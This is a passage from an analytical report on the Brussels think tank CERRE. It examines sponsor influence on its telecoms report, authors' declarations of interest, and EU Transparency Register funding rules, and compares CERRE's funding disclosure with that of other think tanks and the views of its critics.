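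The report's position is close to Vodafone's on spectrum and the open internet, but much further from it on mergers. Feasey and colleagues found limited evidence that operators with more subscribers perform better. They noted that mobile prices are lower in Denmark and Finland than in Germany, and that fixed broadband is cheaper in Hungary than in Italy. These comparisons do not favour two of the report's sponsors, whose home markets are Germany and Italy.

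The report also contained points that Huawei could welcome. It criticised governments for making operators remove Chinese equipment they had already installed in 5G networks, and suggested public funding where security needs impose costs. It did not argue that the equipment should stay. An economist with no sponsor could reasonably make the same point about cost, and operators had as much reason as Huawei to raise it.

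None of this agreement proves that sponsors influenced the report. Vodafone got much of what it wanted on spectrum without supporting the project. Some of that agreement may instead reflect the background of the first-named author, Richard Feasey, who was Vodafone's director of public policy until 2013. The recommendations also fitted the political mood. Stieffatre, in *CERRE also takes up issue of overhauling European telecommunications*, a report for the news service Agence Europe, found them in line with the Letta and Draghi reports and the Commission's own White Paper. Sponsors can also choose projects whose likely conclusions they already share, and so get a report they welcome without asking for changes.

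Disagreement with a sponsor doesn't prove independence either. When sponsors want opposite things, almost any recommendation will disappoint one of them, even one that another sponsor pushed for. A sponsor may also have softened a passage that was harsher in the first draft. A better test would be to compare the drafts with the comments and the final text, or the report with what the same authors had written before the project. CERRE could make the first comparison possible by publishing the comments after the launch. Anyone can attempt the second using the authors' academic work, though people also change their minds for good reasons. A report's independence still matters after its launch. For example, when the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026, Feasey (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act*, compared the proposal with the report's recommendations.

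### What a declaration of interests has to cover

An author can be connected to a company in many ways besides project sponsorship. Winston Maxwell, a CERRE research fellow and head of a department at Télécom Paris, is an example. CERRE's *Co-investment & network sharing* (2020), the page for a webinar on a report Maxwell co-wrote, includes a biography that lists seats on Orange's Data and AI Ethics Council and the scientific advisory board of Arcom, the French media regulator. Maxwell also works on technical standards for trustworthy AI and was once a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells. The biography is more recent than the webinar, so it does not show that Maxwell held the Orange or Arcom role when writing the 2020 report. CERRE's rule on declarations did not yet exist at that time.

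These positions are respectable and CERRE publishes them, but each could matter for a different report. The Orange role would be relevant to a study of telecoms or AI rules, especially one that Orange sponsored, and the Arcom role to a study of media regulation. Maxwell's work on technical standards would be relevant to a paper that recommended using them more. A declaration therefore has to include both paid and unpaid roles, at regulators as well as companies. It should also specify whether each role is paid, which the biography does not.

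Consultants and lawyers need to declare their clients too. Tony Shortall, who co-wrote the telecoms report with nine others, is a director of Telage, a Brussels consultancy. Shortall's biography in the report mentions advice to governments, regulators and firms but does not name them, so a reader cannot tell whether they include any of the report's seven corporate supporters. The front pages have no separate disclosure statement, which could mean that no author had a conflict or that CERRE did not think a statement was necessary. The policy does not define "necessary" or specify who decides. A line in each report such as "the authors declare no conflicts" would remove that ambiguity.

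## What CERRE discloses, and what its critics say

CERRE names its members and the sponsors of each report, but does not publish how much each pays. The EU Transparency Register could provide some of this information. It is a public database in which organisations that try to influence EU policy declare their interests, staff and finances.

### What the Transparency Register requires

The EU Transparency Register's current rules took effect on 1 July 2021. Registration is voluntary, but think tanks and other organisations must register before they can meet commissioners or their private offices. The register's *Guidelines* cover conferences and research as well as meetings, if they aim to influence EU policy. National regulators do not have to register, nor do associations that act only for public authorities, but associations that also act for companies are not exempt.

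An organisation's financial disclosure duties depend on whose interests it says it represents. Think tanks normally register as not representing commercial interests. They must then give their total budget for the last closed year, their main types of funding, and the name and amount of any contributor who paid more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget. An organisation that represents companies' interests gives an estimate of its lobbying costs instead. Like all registered organisations, it must declare any EU grants towards its running costs, but it does not have to declare what its other funders paid. Neither non-profit status nor the label "think tank" determines which rule applies, because a non-profit association can still exist to promote its members' business and the label is only descriptive.

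The 10% threshold would let CERRE leave large payments undisclosed. Its turnover was about €2.68 million in 2024, so it would have to name only funders that paid more than about €268,000. At 2018 prices, a company could have paid a €55,000 fee and sponsored ten projects at €20,000 each without reaching that amount. Still, if CERRE registers as non-commercial and names no funders, that would show that none paid more than 10% of its budget. This would rule out heavy dependence on one company, but not on five companies that each paid 9%.

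CERRE's *Policy on Transparency and Independence* gives its registration number as 015271191850-18. The 2021 version had a different number, 041592911733-05, and the current one does not explain the change. These are the fields to check in the entry:

- **Interests represented.** This determines which financial rules apply to CERRE.
- **Budget and named contributors.** The budget for 2024 should be close to the turnover in the filed accounts. A large difference would need an explanation.
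- **People involved.** The figure should cover only time spent trying to influence EU policy, but it can include academics and volunteers. CERRE had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff in 2024, so a higher number would probably mean that it had counted some of its professors.
- **EU files.** Organisations have to name particular laws or proposals, such as the Digital Services Act, and not just "digital policy". A reader can compare these with the subjects that companies sponsor.
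- **Meetings.** The Commission supplies this list, so it does not depend on CERRE's own account.

LobbyFacts, a website run by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, copies the Register's data and keeps old entries back to 2012, so it is the better place to try the 2021 number. Both groups have criticised CERRE's funding, but the site's figures are the official ones, including any mistakes.

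The number of meetings is easy to misread. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Thinking allowed?* (2016) counted think tanks' contacts with the Commission, but some of these were public events at which a commissioner spoke. With CERRE's private dinners, the count could instead understate contact with companies. If an official records a dinner as a meeting with CERRE, the entry may not show which companies attended.

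Older figures for lobbying costs are even less reliable. In 2016 the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), one of the largest Brussels think tanks, declared costs below €9,999 and the equivalent of 50 full-time lobbyists. CEPS told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did no lobbying and would have entered zero if the form had allowed it. Bruegel, an economics think tank, raised its figure from below €9,999 to at least €3.75 million after the campaigners pointed out how broad the definition was. LobbyFacts objects that think tanks now declare a total budget while companies declare lobbying costs, which makes the two hard to compare. For a reader interested only in CERRE, the budget is more useful because it can be checked against the accounts.

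Readers can check CERRE's list of members against companies' own entries in the Register. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), Amazon declared its link with CERRE only after LobbyControl complained to the Register's secretariat. The omission was Amazon's, not CERRE's, but it shows the risk of relying on one side's declaration alone.

### What outsiders can and cannot find out

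| Subject | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Names of current members, on CERRE's website | Former members, once CERRE updates the list |
| Sponsors of a report | Names, printed in the report | The amount each paid, and whether a named organisation gave money or only advice |
| Total income | Turnover, in the filed accounts | How much came from each category of member |
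| Fee scale | Bands for 2018 and the maximum fees in the 2021 bylaws | The scale now in force |
| Payments by each member | At most, those above 10% of the budget, through the Register | All smaller payments |
| Authors' interests | Biographies, and a disclosure statement "when necessary" | A declaration in every report, and consultants' clients |

The most important omission is how much each funder pays. Readers of the November 2025 paper on the AI Act can see that Amazon, Microsoft and Tata Consultancy Services supported it, but not whether they split the cost equally or one of them paid most of it. Outsiders also cannot work out how much Microsoft pays CERRE each year in membership fees and project funding. If CERRE published its current fee scale, they could at least estimate the membership fee from the company's category and size.

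### How other think tanks compare

Some think tanks publish more about their funding than CERRE does. The Centre for European Reform in London depends largely on private donations, and CER (2022) says that it makes them public and has enough sources that no single donor can influence its conclusions. CERRE makes much the same argument about its own funding, but the Centre for European Reform has also shown the size of donations. Corporate Europe Observatory used the centre's 2014–15 list to report that a group of financial, digital and energy companies had each given between €11,000 and €50,000. Such ranges are less precise than exact sums, but they let readers tell small donors from large ones.

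Bruegel discloses more than CERRE. *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a paper for the French government's planning commission, cites Bruegel's annual report as an example of one that names each donor and the amount given. The European Policy Centre's disclosure is closer to CERRE's. It names its members, and outsiders can learn that its total income is about €5.7 million a year and that it relies heavily on EU institutions. Its corporate fees were known in 2016.

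Corporate fees at four Brussels think tanks, as Corporate Europe Observatory reported them, suggest that CERRE was an expensive one to join:

| Think tank | Annual corporate fee | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of Europe | €2,050, or €6,850 for VIP members | 2016 |
| European Policy Centre | €2,500 to €10,000 | 2016 |
| CEPS | €6,000 to €18,000, or €30,000 for the "Inner Circle" | 2016 |
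| Bruegel | €50,000 for most companies | 2014 |
| CERRE | €20,000 to €55,000, with a higher band above that | 2018 |

CERRE's bands covered all types of member, not only companies. Still, only Bruegel, which was much larger, charged companies comparable amounts. A fee of €50,000 was a little over 1% of the costs Bruegel declared in 2016, but would have been 3.6% of CERRE's income in 2018. Losing a company that paid this fee would therefore have mattered about three times as much to CERRE as to Bruegel.

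Blum also ranks 20 Brussels think tanks by how diverse their funding is. The score gives equal weight to the number of funders and the number of types of funder, such as companies, foundations or national governments. CERRE comes eighth, with 29 funders of three types, and Bruegel comes first, with 60 funders of five types. The score ignores how much each funder gives, so a think tank with 29 funders would score the same whether one company provided nine tenths of its money or all 29 gave equal amounts. The ranking therefore supports CERRE's claim to have many funders, but does not show whether any of them dominates.

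The figure of 29 is also well below the "close to fifty" members CERRE reported in 2020. Members may have left, or Blum may not have counted universities that pay little. Blum relied on annual reports and the Register, and warns that think tanks' disclosures are patchy.

Another advantage of Bruegel is that members' regular contributions, which are not tied to any project, make up 70% of its budget, compared with 46% at CERRE in 2024. According to Blum, people generally consider untied, diversified or multi-year funding the best suited to unbiased research. This is a judgement rather than a measured effect, but it fits the difference between fees and sponsorship at CERRE.

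### The criticism of technology funding

Campaigners argue that technology companies pay think tanks because officials trust a think tank more than a lobbyist. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, makes the most careful version of this argument. It accepts that each think tank may believe in its own analysis, but argues that companies mostly fund those whose analysis supports them. One position then looks widely shared because so many think tanks take it. This can happen without anyone changing what an author writes, so rules that protect authors from interference would not prevent it.

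SOMO does not mention CERRE. One of SOMO's targets, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the criticism "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer SOMO's criticism, because a company has good reason to fund people who already agree with it.

*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examined the think tank links declared by the ten digital companies that spent the most on lobbying the EU. Eight of them declared links with CERRE, which put it among the four policy groups with the most. The report found CERRE's study on the Digital Markets Act "rather balanced", with perhaps no direct link to the companies' agenda.

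This is probably the best outside evidence in CERRE's favour, because the groups behind it wanted tougher rules for these companies and had no reason to flatter a think tank the companies funded. But it concerns only one study, and the groups don't explain how they judged that study's balance. They also still saw the funding as a problem, arguing that a conflict of interest can be subtle and can affect how a think tank covers legislation in the medium term. They offer no evidence that this had happened at CERRE. Testing the claim would require following CERRE's work on platforms over several years and noting which subjects it avoided.

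*Think Tanks & NGOs and Big Tech Firms*, a list by the Brussels lobbyists' association AALEP, names eight companies linked to CERRE: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Huawei, Amazon, Qualcomm and Vodafone. The list reuses the campaigners' wording, so it is not independent confirmation, and it is undated, so it does not show who belongs now. Vodafone's membership is worth checking, because if it was a member in 2024, it could have commented on the scope of that year's telecoms report without sponsoring it. That would weaken the comparison between its views and the report's.

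Counting links can also exaggerate influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network* reports that one in five registered participants, including eight think tanks, at the Commission's 2024 workshops on the Digital Markets Act had a link to a company the law restricts. CERRE would probably count as linked on such a measure because Amazon and Microsoft support its reports, even if its researchers criticised both companies.

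The debate has since turned to American money. Follow the Money's *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking* traces a third of the funding of Brussels' most influential think tanks to US sources. The Good Lobby's summary, *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* (2025), puts the American share at €115 million or more out of about €350 million, and does not mention CERRE. Blum objects that the total comes largely from wholly American organisations such as the Atlantic Council. Blum's own sample of 21 think tanks, which includes CERRE, received at least €4 million a year from American sources, about €1 million of it from Google. Neither total shows how much American money CERRE received.

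Blum treats CERRE more favourably than the campaigners do. Blum separated genuine research centres from institutes that act for private interests, and classed CERRE as a genuine research centre. The paper doesn't explain individual classifications, so this is only mild support for CERRE. Blum also finds no strict causal link between funding and research, but thinks funding can skew research as a whole if a think tank lacks adequate governance.

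### CERRE's answer

CERRE's defence is that its members include both regulators and rival companies, that it names each project's supporters, and that every new member promises to respect the researchers' independence. It sets this out in its independence policy, which does not mention these critics.

CERRE's mixed membership is good evidence against the charge that one company controls it, but weaker evidence against Corporate Europe Observatory's argument that companies which compete in the market often want the same policies. The campaigners made that argument about Friends of Europe, in a report that does not discuss CERRE. They also overstate it, because telecoms operators and online platforms have fought over policy for years. Where companies do agree, as they may on lighter duties under the AI Act, any disagreement within CERRE has to come from the regulators and academics.

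In its defence, CERRE does not address SOMO's argument about selection. It could reply that regulators also choose to pay for membership, and would have little reason to stay if its reports always favoured companies. That is a fair point, but membership also gives regulators access to officials and experts, and the companies that pay for projects can still leave a subject unfunded.

Bank and colleagues asked for more disclosure than CERRE provides. They wanted think tanks to consider cutting their ties with the largest technology companies and, at least, to disclose all funding. They also thought officials should avoid closed events, events held under the Chatham House rule, and events with undisclosed sponsors. Cutting ties or opening every discussion would change what CERRE is, since private contact between companies and officials is a large part of what members pay for. CERRE could publish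 payments without such a change, starting with bands like those of the Centre for European Reform, which would not require it to reveal any company's exact fee.
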